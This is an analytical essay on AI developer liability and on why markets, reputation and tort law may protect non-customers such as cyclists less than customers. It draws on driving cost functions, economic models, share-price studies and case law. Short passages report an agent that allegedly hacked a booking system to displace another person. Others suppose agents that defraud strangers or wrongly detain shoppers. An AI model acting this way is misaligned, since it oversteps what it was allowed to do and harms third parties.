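# Developer liability and the weight AI systems give to harms to non-customers

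## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Developer liability is the legal responsibility of companies that build AI systems for the harm those systems cause. It affects how the systems behave, because a company has more reason to prevent harm it will have to pay for. Some legal scholars and economists conclude that if a developer pays less for harm to non-customers than for harm to customers, its systems will protect non-customers less well than they should.

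For example, a self-driving car may come up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The program can pull out at once and leave the cyclist one metre of room, or wait ten seconds for a gap in the oncoming traffic and leave two metres. Waiting delays the passenger but lowers the risk to the cyclist.

A planner of the kind in *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) generates candidate paths in each planning cycle, scores them with a cost function, and takes the one with the lowest score. The cost function adds up whatever the engineers want the car to avoid, such as delay, hard braking or closeness to other road users, each multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts against the others. In *AutonoVi* (2017), a research planner, the engineers set one weight higher for passing pedestrians and bicycles than for passing vehicles, so the car gives them more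 room. If they lowered that weight, the car would pass closer. If they left an outcome out of the formula, the planner would not take it into account, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues pointed out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the main safety standards for road vehicles contain no definition of safety that an engineer could turn into an objective, so they don't settle what the weights should be.

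Giving cyclists more room does not always take more time. Noronha and Oh (2026), in *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning*, compared two programs with human drivers on 60 test trajectories involving cyclists. Their program took 233 seconds, with 31.6 percent of the car's states unsafe by their measure. An earlier method took 199 seconds, with 36.8 percent unsafe, so the safer of the two programs was slower. The human drivers were both slower and less safe than Noronha and Oh's program, at 253 seconds and 39 percent.

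### Customers, strangers and the law

Here, a customer is a person or firm that buys or uses the system, such as the passenger. Customers include users who give their attention instead of money. A non-customer is anyone else the system can harm, such as the cyclist.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil applied the term to AI in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he explained that users who are harmed can demand compensation or switch to a competitor, while third parties have no market leverage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The court system buys the software, but it can be biased against the accused. The paper predicts that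 AI companies will invest too little in preventing harms of this sort.

The law can put pressure on developers that the market does not, and how much depends on the rule. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by releasing the driving software without testing it around bicycles. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Product liability covers makers and sellers of defective products. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards that varies among US states. The paper adds that US courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it comes inside a physical one, such as a car. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, an Axios news report from August, says that an EU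 directive due in December 2026 will make it easier to seek compensation for defective commercial AI software.

None of these rules formally gives less weight to harm to strangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. If the cyclist counts for less, the reason must be something that happens between the injury and the payment.

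### The exposure weight

Exposure is what a developer can expect a harm to cost it. The exposure weight of a group $g$ is that expected cost for each dollar of harm the system does to the group, and it has three parts:

$$w_g = b_g + r_g + \ell_g$$

Here $b_g$ is what buyers will pay the developer to avoid a dollar of harm to the group, $r_g$ is what the developer loses through damage to its reputation, and $\ell_g$ is what it pays in damages, settlements, fines and legal fees. To avoid double counting, a sale lost because the buyer foresaw the danger belongs in $b_g$, and a sale lost after news coverage of the harm belongs in $r_g$.

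As a hypothetical example, suppose buyers would pay 5 cents to spare a cyclist a dollar of harm, and bad publicity from that harm would cost the developer another 5 cents. If one injured cyclist in four collects damages, and those damages cover 80 percent of the loss, liability adds an average of 20 cents. The total is 30 cents per dollar of harm, so the cyclist's exposure weight is 0.3.

In the narrow-road example, if the passenger's time is worth 18 dollars an hour, the ten-second wait costs 5 cents. If pulling out at once raises the chance of killing the cyclist by one in a hundred million, expressing that risk in dollars requires a value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation defines by what people would be willing to pay for small reductions in the risk of death. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*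 (2021) currently sets this value at 14.2 million dollars, so the extra risk amounts to 14.2 cents. A developer that counted the harm in full would make the car wait. At a weight of 0.3, the risk counts as about 4.3 cents, less than the delay, and the car pulls out. The car waits only if the weight is above roughly 0.35.

Under the standard of equal moral weight, a harm matters as much whoever suffers it, so every group should have a weight of 1. A developer that expects to pay for half of every harm gives passengers and cyclists the same weight, but that weight is below 1. The claim about non-customers requires both that their weight is below 1 and that it is lower than customers' weight.

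Weights can also exceed 1, for example because of reputation. *Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) recounts how a Mercedes-Benz executive implied in 2016 that the company's future cars would save their occupants even at the expense of pedestrians' lives. Within days, public outcry led the company to say he had been misquoted and to promise the highest possible safety for all road users. No pedestrian had been hurt and no court was involved. The episode is evidence that $r_g$ for strangers is above zero, but not evidence of how any Mercedes was programmed.

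A single number per group also simplifies how legal cost depends on care. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for any remaining harm, so its legal cost can be high just below the standard of care and zero just above it. A low average weight therefore does not by itself prove that the developer took too little care.

Dollars are convenient here because they allow a delay and a death to be counted in one sum. Knox and colleagues suggest building a driving objective this way, as the change in net profit across all stakeholders. But official dollar values depend on people's incomes and agencies' methods. The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 9.1 million dollars for 2012, and rising prices and real incomes account for the increase since then. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*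 values travel time as a percentage of hourly income, so a program that used each passenger's own income would hurry more for a rich passenger than for a poor one. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the US consumer safety agency began valuing a child's life at twice an adult's in 2024 and stopped in February 2026, although children mattered no less after the change. Some harms, such as the humiliation of appearing in a fake sexual image, have no agreed dollar value.

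### Three claims of rising strength

People who say that AI systems neglect strangers because of liability may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is about incentives: non-customers have lower exposure weights than customers, and those weights are below 1. Researchers could test this without looking inside a company or a program, by comparing what developers lose through reduced sales, bad publicity and lawsuits with the size of the harm to each group. An argument from self-protection also supports the claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that people who risk hurting themselves always have some reason to be careful, even when they are insured, because money does not undo pain. They lack that reason when the person who would be hurt is someone else.

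A stronger claim is that companies' decisions follow those incentives. Casey writes that profit-seeking firms' robots "will not maximize morality, but minimize liability." He imagines five teenagers who chase a ball into the road in front of an autonomous car, which must either hit them or swerve and injure its passenger. Under strict liability, the firm pays for everyone it injures, and one payout is cheaper than five, so a car that minimizes liability would swerve. If the law instead bars claims by victims whose own carelessness contributed to the accident, the teenagers can collect nothing but the passenger still can, so the same car would drive straight on, even though the two cases are morally identical.

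This thought experiment is a good template for a real test, in which researchers would find places where a court or legislature changed the rule while demand stayed the same, and check whether safety spending or design changed too. Internal documents that price a harm by its expected payout would also be evidence. Casey's own real-world example, that Tesla tied the speed of its Autopilot system to the posted limit, is weaker because a company that cared only about safety might have done the same. He concedes in a footnote that insurers, media backlash, technical limits and uncertainty in the courts complicate his account, but answers that they would make the robots' conduct more nuanced but no more ethical. He dismisses backlash, at least, too quickly, because public anger can make a harm costly to a company even when no court would award damages for it.

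Companies' published aims can be read in more than one way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, lists preventing serious harm to "users or others" among its goals. It separately lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm", so OpenAI evidently considers its own exposure. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the document also explains how the company balances its goals, but a published policy cannot show how well the company would protect others if harming them carried no legal or reputational risk.

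The strongest claim concerns behaviour: systems in use actually protect non-customers less, and do so because of exposure. Part of this can be checked without access to anyone's motives. Knox and colleagues show how to read a price off an objective. Take three outcomes, a crash, staying parked and a successful trip, and find the probability of success $p$ at which the objective scores the gamble and the safe default equally:

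$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

The closer $p$ is to 1, the more heavily the objective penalises a crash. Of nine published objectives for learned driving that were tested, seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to never setting out. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed a program to crash 2,000 times as often as drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 are estimated to.

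An investigator could test for neglect of strangers by running the calculation twice, once with the passenger injured in the crash and once with the cyclist, and comparing the weight given to each injury. If the objective is secret, the investigator could instead compare the system's behaviour in simulated scenes that differ only in who is at risk. Neither test shows why a gap exists. To attribute it to liability, the investigator would have to show that the system's behaviour changes when the developer's exposure to liability changes.

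### Other explanations for the same pattern

The nine objectives are a warning on this point, because they gave collisions far too little weight even though they came from research projects and no injured stranger was going to sue over them. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their objectives, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. Engineers also have a technical reason to keep the collision penalty light, since a heavy one can teach a half-trained program that the best policy is never to move. Noronha and Oh (2020), however, call the driving algorithms of the time too cautious when passing cyclists. Their remark is about research methods and they do not measure the excess caution, but if developers were simply neglecting strangers, we would expect too little caution instead.

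Missing data could also produce a gap. Noronha and Oh report that records of crashes involving cyclists are plentiful but contain little about the moments before impact, and that few databases cover ordinary encounters. Companies, by contrast, hear from their customers all the time. If missing data is the whole explanation, better data about cyclists should close the gap without a change in the law. But this explanation may not be fully separate from liability, because a company with little at stake when cyclists are hurt has little reason to pay for data about them.

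Developers also have a revenue motive, which depends on what the harmful behaviour earns rather than on exposure, which is what the harm costs them. Even if passengers and cyclists had identical exposure weights, the system could still put cyclists at greater risk because customers pay for quick rides. Revenue also gives companies a reason to harm their own customers whenever the harmful feature is popular, which an explanation based only on harm to non-customers does not predict.

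Finally, users may want this behavior. A passenger who selects a "hurry" setting has made a choice that the developer merely carried out. One could test this by comparing how much room the same car leaves cyclists with and without a passenger. If it leaves more room when empty, the passenger's wishes are probably part of the cause, although an empty taxi on its way to the next fare still has a commercial reason to hurry.

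These explanations can all be partly true, and how much each contributes matters for policy. If engineers do not know how to predict what a cyclist will do, higher damages give the company a reason to find out, but they will not make the car safer immediately.

### Who counts as a non-customer

A child asleep in the back of the car is a customer, because the child is using the car even though somebody else paid. When a parent asks a chatbot about fever medicine, the sick child neither buys nor uses the chatbot and so is by definition a non-customer. But the parent would pay a great deal to avoid a wrong dose, so $b_g$ is high and the child's exposure weight may be close to the parent's own. The cyclist has nobody on the buyer's side who cares about them in this way. Strangers are exposed because nobody in the transaction cares about them, and whether someone is a customer is only a rough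 guide to whether anyone does.

The claim does not cover workers who label disturbing images to train a system, even though they neither buy nor use it. Their injury comes from making the system rather than from anything it does, and the weights in a deployed system's objective do not govern how its makers treat their workforce. These workers also have a contract through which they can in principle bargain over pay and conditions. The claim does cover them when the finished system harms them as it might harm anybody else.

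The hardest case is the other party in a negotiation that an AI agent conducts for its user. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls for the model to be honest and considerate toward that party without representing its interests. Most of this deliberately unequal treatment is unobjectionable. If the agent talks a seller down by 100 dollars, the seller's loss is the buyer's gain, and equal moral weight does not require an agent to bargain for both sides. Deceiving the seller is objectionable, however, and so is what allegedly happened in Australia, where, Axios reported, a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class and the agent hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. A count of harms to non-customers should include a place lost to hacking, but not one lost to a faster booker, which is ordinary competition.

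## Why markets and reputation protect customers better than strangers

A car company would have a reason to protect the people inside its cars even if courts never made it pay for injuries. A buyer who expects one model to do her 20 dollars more harm than another will pay 20 dollars less for it, so the company gains by removing the danger whenever that costs less than 20 dollars. Hay and Spier (2004), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, accept that a well-functioning market largely addresses injuries to buyers in this way. They study injuries to other people, such as a neighbour hit in the eye by a stone from a lawnmower or a pedestrian hit by a car. These losses lower the price only if something makes the buyer take account of them.

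This can decide whether a company builds a safety feature. Suppose a feature costs 30 dollars per car and cuts the expected harm to occupants by 20 dollars and to pedestrians by 50. Occupants have an exposure weight of 1. Pedestrians have a weight of 0.1, perhaps because few of those injured ever collect damages. In dollars, the feature is worth this much to the company:

$$1 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 50 = 25$$

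That is less than it costs, so the company leaves it out, although it would prevent 70 dollars of harm. Now swap the two benefits, so that occupants gain 50 dollars and pedestrians 20. The feature still costs 30 dollars and still prevents 70 dollars of harm, but its value to the company has doubled:

$$1 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 20 = 52$$

The company builds this one. It would build the first one too if the pedestrians' weight rose to 0.2.

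A weight of 1 for occupants is a best case that requires buyers to know how dangerous the car is. Hay and Spier note that the market works less well when buyers misjudge the risk or the maker knows more than they do. If occupants noticed only half the danger to themselves, the second feature would be worth 27 dollars and the company would leave it out as well. People who use AI products often cannot tell how safe those products are, so the gap between customers and strangers may be narrower than it is for lawnmowers, because customers are badly protected too.

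### Why it matters whether the user can pay

Hay and Spier model a competitive market for a product that sometimes injures a third party while its owner is using it. The maker spends $x$ on the safety of each unit, and the user spends $y$, in money or effort, on being careful. The probability of an injury is $\pi(x,y)$. It falls as either of them spends more, though each further dollar helps less than the one before. The injured person loses $d$. Leaving aside other production costs, the full cost to society of one unit is

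$$C = x + y + \pi(x,y)\,d$$

In the best outcome, $x$ and $y$ together minimize $C$, and people buy the product if it is worth at least $C$ to them.

Suppose the law makes the user, and only the user, pay for the injury. Competition drives the price down to the maker's cost, $x$. A user with wealth $w$ cannot pay more than $w$ in damages, so a unit costs the user

$$x + y + \pi(x,y)\,\min(d,w)$$

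If $w$ is at least as large as $d$, the two formulas are the same. The user then wants exactly the safety features that are best for society, and a maker that offers anything else loses the sale. This is Hay and Spier's Proposition 1, and it holds even if users are selfish. A driver who would owe 100,000 dollars for hitting a pedestrian, and could pay it, should be willing to spend up to 100 dollars on brakes that lower the chance of such a crash by one in a thousand.

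A driver with only 10,000 dollars to lose would pay no more than 10 dollars for the same brakes. Economists call people who cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof." In this model, their demand for safety gives the pedestrian an exposure weight of $w/d$, here 0.1. Hay and Spier add that the results are similar when users have plenty of money but courts seldom hold them responsible. Either way, users take too little care and makers build in too little safety. People also buy too much of the product, because what they pay leaves out part of the harm.

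Hay and Spier's proposed remedy is residual-manufacturer liability, under which the user pays as much of the damage as he can and the maker pays the rest. The maker adds its expected share, $\pi(x,y)(d-w)$, to the price. Through the price, his care and the damages he pays, the user now bears all of $C$, and competition rewards every safety feature that prevents more harm than it costs. Users are still too careless, because an accident can cost them at most $w$. But making the maker pay all the damages would leave users no financial reason to be careful, and Hay and Spier assume that a maker cannot supervise its product after selling it. According to their Proposition 2, no other strict liability rule does better, provided that users are alike in their wealth and in the harm they tend to cause.

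When users differ, the rule can backfire. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs 10 dollars to make. Ninety-nine buyers in a hundred never hurt anyone and value it at 12.99 dollars. The hundredth causes 300 dollars of harm, values the product at 310.01 dollars and cannot pay for any of the damage. If the maker is not liable, the price is 10 dollars and everybody buys. If the maker is liable, the price rises to 13 dollars to cover the average harm of 3 dollars. The harmless buyers then leave, and the price rises to 310 dollars, which only the harmful buyer will pay. For every hundred people, the net benefit to society falls from about 296 dollars to one cent. The example leaves out the rule's main benefit, because nobody in it can make the product safer.

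An image generator with many harmless users and a few determined abusers could be a market of this kind. But a developer that runs the generator on its own servers can see requests and refuse them, which a lawnmower company cannot do. That weakens the case for making the user pay first.

Hay and Spier also assume that every victim is compensated automatically, and they ignore the cost of lawsuits. In practice some victims never sue, so even a rule that covers all harm on paper leaves victims bearing part of it.

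### What share prices show about reputation

A company that avoids liability in court may still lose business when people hear what it did. Economists have tried to measure this loss with event studies. They compare how the company's shares moved when the bad news came out with how they would normally have moved, given what the whole market did. They then subtract any fines and compensation from the resulting loss in the company's value. The remainder is the reputational loss, which should reflect the business that investors expect the company to lose.

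Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used this method in the United Kingdom. Financial regulators there normally announced nothing at the time until they had finished an investigation and fixed the penalty, so investors learned everything on one day. Armour, Mayer and Polo began with 341 enforcement cases from 2001 to January 2011 and dropped those against individuals and unlisted companies, leaving 83. They then removed cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was still unknown, or something else might have moved the share price, leaving 40. The table gives the average results as percentages of a company's market value.

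| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Change in share value over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0 |
| Change left after subtracting payments | −2.31 | +0.43 |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was 1.41 percent of market value, roughly nine times the average fine, or closer to five times if compensation is counted along with the fines. The entire loss came from cases in which the victims were customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, share prices rose very slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

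Armour and colleagues' explanation is that trading partners respond to news about how a company treats trading partners. Savers have much more reason to go elsewhere when they read that an insurer sold its customers unsuitable policies than when they read that a bank failed to report its trades properly.

But the third-party cases are a poor proxy for harms such as a cyclist's injury. Of the 14 cases, seven were failures to report transactions and four were lapses in checks against money laundering, so hardly any had a victim whom a newspaper could interview. With so few cases, the published statistics imply a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a real loss of 1 percent. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger. The difference shrinks from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points after Armour and colleagues control for factors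 such as company size and the financial crisis, but it remains statistically significant.

Pollution is a closer comparison, because it can physically harm people who never dealt with the company. One case in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) is a storage tank that burst in 1986 and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' share prices fell, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. A summary of that study by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, reports a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and an average fall of 1.69 percent on the first report of an allegation. Legal penalties left about a fifth of the loss unexplained. That remainder could be damage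 to reputation, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same answer for both the old cases and more recent ones. They also found that average legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value, which is worrying if the law is what deters polluters. Reputation plays a much larger role when the victims are investors. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimate that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over seven and a half times as much through reputation as through legal penalties.

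In the VoxEU column *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much greater penalties when third parties are the victims. Regulators in their sample had done the reverse, with fines and compensation together averaging 0.19 percent of market value in third-party cases and 0.31 percent in customer and investor cases.

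Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) doubt that reputation matters much for either group. *How Much Do Corporate Defendants Really Lose?* examined 83,260 lawsuits in US federal courts and concluded that, except in securities cases, share value fell because of factors other than reputation, such as media coverage and the prospect of further lawsuits. Armour and colleagues suggest that these lawsuits may have concerned less serious misconduct on average. If Haslem and colleagues are right, reputation protects customers less than the UK figures suggest, and any gap between customers and strangers must come mainly from what buyers will pay for and what courts award.

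### From banks and polluters to AI companies

The reasoning behind these findings does not depend on what a company sells, but direct evidence about AI is thin. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, ran an event study of 120 AI failures at listed companies. Share prices fell, most of all after failures of accuracy, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. This ranking fits the argument, since inaccurate answers mainly affect the people who use a service, while unfair decisions often fall on people who don't. But it fits only roughly, because Song and colleagues sorted the failures by type rather than by victim, and a safety failure can injure either a customer or a stranger.

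A company can also lose a great deal without hurting anyone. According to *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of documented language model failures, a factual error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of its parent company, Alphabet. Investors had learned something about the product's quality, and that seems to have been enough to lower the company's value.

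Damage to reputation was the main harm to the company deploying the system in almost 90 percent of the incidents in *RealHarm*. About a fifth of those incidents had severe consequences, and the company often took the system offline. These figures probably overstate how well reputation protects people, since *RealHarm* could include only failures that somebody had made public. An applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake. But anyone can post a screenshot of a chatbot's appalling answer, so some AI failures are far more visible than a bank's reporting lapse. We should therefore expect reputation to give strangers some protection against vivid harms and very little against harms that are hidden or spread thinly over many people.

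Competitors may also suffer some of the reputational damage. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, other German car makers suffered a loss of reputation equal to 34.6 percent of a year's US sales, according to an estimate cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). A developer deciding how much to spend on safety has no financial reason to count losses to its rivals.

### Buyers, employees and investors who care about strangers

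The analysis so far applies when everyone who deals with the company is selfish. In their 1999 paper, Karpoff and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which customers may boycott a polluter, employees and suppliers may demand more money to work with it, and towns may make it harder for the company to open new sites. Even mild pressure of this kind could change the outcome of the 30-dollar example. If buyers were willing to pay 5 dollars more per car for the pedestrians' sake, the company would break even on the first feature. But buyers would have to know that the feature exists and what it does for pedestrians, and they can't easily judge from a showroom or a taxi app how a driving program treats people outside the car.

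Selfish customers can protect strangers too, when the same fault endangers both. A passenger who hears that a car failed to detect a pedestrian may well wonder whether it would detect a truck. But the passenger's self-interest doesn't protect the cyclist on the narrow road, because keeping the cyclist safe delays the passenger by ten seconds.

Some evidence suggests that investors put pressure on companies. Flammer (2013) found that share prices fell on news that a company had harmed the environment, though either disapproval or expected fines could cause such a fall. In the US lawsuits studied in *Rhetoric, Reality, and Reputation* (2019), companies known for social responsibility lost more when they faced environmental allegations, and lobbying reduced the loss. An AI developer that advertises its concern for the public may likewise have more to lose from hurting a stranger than one that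 does not.

AI investors may respond more to regulation than to sympathy for people who are harmed. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to measure how sensitive companies' shares were to different kinds of news about AI risk. Sensitivity to news about information, governance and regulation was associated with a difference in returns of about half a percent a month, but the pattern did not hold for every kind of risk. The study did not separate harms to customers from harms to strangers, so it is only indirect evidence on whether markets protect customers better.

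Managers may feel less pressure than their companies do. Smith's *CEOs' Reputations Not Damaged by Environmental Lawsuits* describes research in which chief executives who left after contract lawsuits often had worse job prospects, but environmental lawsuits did no such damage. Contract lawsuits come from a company's trading partners, so the job market for executives seems to follow the same pattern as share prices.

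### Robotaxi companies

Hay and Spier's problem arises because one party designs the product and another, who may have little money, uses it. A robotaxi company can be maker, driver and owner at once, so that it chooses both $x$ and $y$, and it usually has more money than a private motorist. After an Uber test car hit a person in Arizona, Carrier Management (2018) quoted a specialist in driverless-car regulation who contrasted the crash with an earlier one in Florida, where the victim had bought the Tesla and was using it. In Arizona, Uber controlled the car "in every sense" and the victim was an outsider.

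If a robotaxi company paid in full for every injury, the 30-dollar feature would be worth 70 dollars to it whichever group benefited. Because the company is the maker, driver and owner, compensation doesn't depend on a user who may have no money, and the company has a harder time shifting the blame. It may still not pay in full, because an injured pedestrian has to win a case or reach a settlement.

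Harming a stranger can still ruin a company, as it did Cruise, a robotaxi firm owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car, which then dragged the victim 20 feet to the kerb. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that the victim received a settlement of roughly 10 million dollars, that California regulators fined Cruise, and that General Motors closed it in December 2024. If the injury alone had caused all of this, the pedestrian's exposure weight would have been far above 1. But the regulators had also concluded that Cruise was less than truthful about the incident, and a more candid company might have survived. The case is also weak evidence of market pressure, because *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* attributes Cruise's exit to physical harm combined with a regulatory shutdown,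 not to passengers who stopped riding.

In January 2026 a car operated by Waymo, another robotaxi company, struck a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica. The car was empty, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The company therefore had no passenger's safety to weigh against the child's, and no human driver to share the blame. How much such an injury costs the company depends largely on what the law allows the child to recover.

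## How the law prices a harm to a stranger

If an AI system harms someone who never used it, that person collects nothing unless their legal claim survives several stages, and the claim can lose value at each one. Somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the system. The developer must have owed the victim a duty of care and must not be immune from the claim. The victim has to prove that the developer was careless or its product was defective, and that this caused the injury. A court then sets the damages, which may not cover the whole loss, and the victim has to collect them.

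| Stage | Illustrative factor | Expected payment so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm and traces it to the system | 0.5 | $500,000 |
| The developer owed a duty and has no immunity | 0.6 | $300,000 |
| The victim proves fault or defect, and causation | 0.5 | $150,000 |
| Share of the loss that damages cover | 0.6 | $90,000 |
| Share of the damages that the victim collects | 0.9 | $81,000 |

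These factors are invented, and each assumes that the claim got through the stages above it. None is extreme, but together they reduce the developer's expected payment to 81,000 dollars. If buyers and bad publicity add nothing, the stranger's exposure weight is about 0.08, and damages would have to be about twelve times larger to raise it to 1. Most claims settle before trial, but a company rarely settles for much more than it expects a trial to cost.

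Because the factors multiply, fully fixing the weakest stage would raise the expected payment the most. The payment would double to 162,000 dollars if someone traced every harm, but would rise only to 90,000 dollars if every victim collected in full.

Most of these discounts also apply to customers. The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that non-customers' weight is below 1, but not the claim that courts treat them worse than customers. Whether courts do depends on the details of each stage.

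### Tracing the harm

Unlike a car passenger, who knows which car she was riding in, the victims of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model helped the attacker, or whose model it was. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers partly control how hard it is to trace the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of what people do with it. If it instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download and run a copy, and victims will struggle to show which model the attacker used.

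The need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to choose a release that is easier to misuse. If publishing the weights cut the chance of tracing a harm from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected payment in the example would fall from $81,000 to $16,200. The developer could then cause five times as much harm for the same expected payment. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may decide that the riskier release was itself careless.

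Developers also have a reason not to look for dangers. A company that tests its product thoroughly can point to the tests as proof of care, but the results may also help a plaintiff show that the product causes harm and that the company knew. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, and Ramakrishnan notes that regulators can push them to test anyway. He finds no comparable regulation for the most advanced AI models.

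### Duty and immunity

Courts once held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care largely to whoever had bought the product from it, with exceptions for things like poisons and explosives. New York's highest court abandoned that limit in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), which appears in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown out of it when the spokes of one wheel, made of bad wood, crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and failed to inspect it, but argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo replied that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car. Under the ruling, a manufacturer must make a product carefully, with or without a contract, if the product is likely to be dangerous when badly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than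 the buyer will use it without testing it.

MacPherson was a customer in the sense used here, because he had bought the car and was riding in it. *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969) concerned the rights of people outside the car. Sandra Elmore's station wagon was six weeks old when a driver behind her saw sparks under it. The station wagon then swerved across the road and hit Anna May Waters's car. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose, but the trial judge stopped both women's cases before the jury could decide them. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that strict liability for defective products protects bystanders as well as buyers and users, and that it applies to dealers as well as manufacturers.

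The court added that bystanders, if anything, deserve more protection than buyers. A buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable manufacturer, but Waters had no say in what Elmore drove. Missouri's highest court quoted the passage in *Giberson v. Ford Motor Company* (1974). The Delaware Supreme Court, in *Martin v. Ryder Truck Rental, Inc* (1976), applied strict liability in favour of a bystander against a truck rental company. But the California court gave bystanders only the same protection as buyers, so a bystander with a physical injury has roughly the same claim as a customer.

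Strangers whose losses are purely financial or emotional are in a much weaker position. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that negligence law mainly protects people against bodily injury and property damage. Emotional distress often does not count unless it comes with some physical harm, and courts often dismiss claims for purely financial losses because such losses can spread without limit. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an inaccurate report on a client, and a company that relied on the report to lend the client money suffered a loss. Cardozo, who had widened the duty of care in *MacPherson*, refused to widen it for the lender and denied its negligence claim.

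Ramakrishnan shows how this could leave victims of AI without a remedy. If a developer carelessly releases an AI agent that defrauds a stranger while trying to keep its user's business profitable, existing negligence doctrine gives the stranger no claim against the developer. A shopper also has no negligence claim if a shop's AI system mistakes her for a thief and locks her in, because most courts recognise false imprisonment only when it is intentional. For harms like these, the duty factor may be close to zero rather than 0.6.

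Choi notes that courts often justify the rule on financial losses by saying that contracts should allocate them. That makes some sense for a customer, who at least has a contract with the developer, but a stranger has no contract to rely on. The rule is therefore one place where the law does favour customers.

The rule has exceptions. Choi mentions professional malpractice and some data breaches, and defamation law covers certain false statements. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee was a particular risk. Ramakrishnan thinks courts could reason similarly about a developer that had seen its models deceive people in tests.

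### Misuse by other people

Many harms from AI involve a human wrongdoer, such as a hacker or someone who makes fake sexual images. Courts are reluctant to make one person pay for another's wrongdoing. They have ruled, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. But Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that those who possess anthrax must guard against its theft and criminal use. An AI model that can design a pathogen is more like the anthrax than the car, while one that writes emails is more like the car.

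Ramakrishnan disagrees with people in the industry who, he says, think developers should never pay for misuse. But he also thinks making them pay for all of it would be a mistake. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. A developer that had to pay for every such theft might stop offering lessons, which would hurt honest students far more than thieves.

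This is a serious objection to treating a weight of 1 as the ideal in every case, because strangers also receive benefits that earn the developer nothing. Suppose answering a question is worth 10 dollars to society but earns the developer only one, and the expected harm to strangers is 2 dollars. A developer that had to pay for the full harm would refuse, even though answering would do 8 dollars of net good. At a weight of 0.08 it would answer. But it would also answer if the expected harm were 12 dollars, which is more than the answer is worth, because it would pay less than a dollar for that harm. A low weight therefore makes up for the missing revenue only by accident.

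Weil proposes keeping strict liability and subsidising the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would still leave the developer with a reason to refuse each risky question. He prefers a negligence rule, under which the developer pays only if it was unreasonable to give the answer, though this requires courts to judge many difficult trade-offs well.

### Section 230

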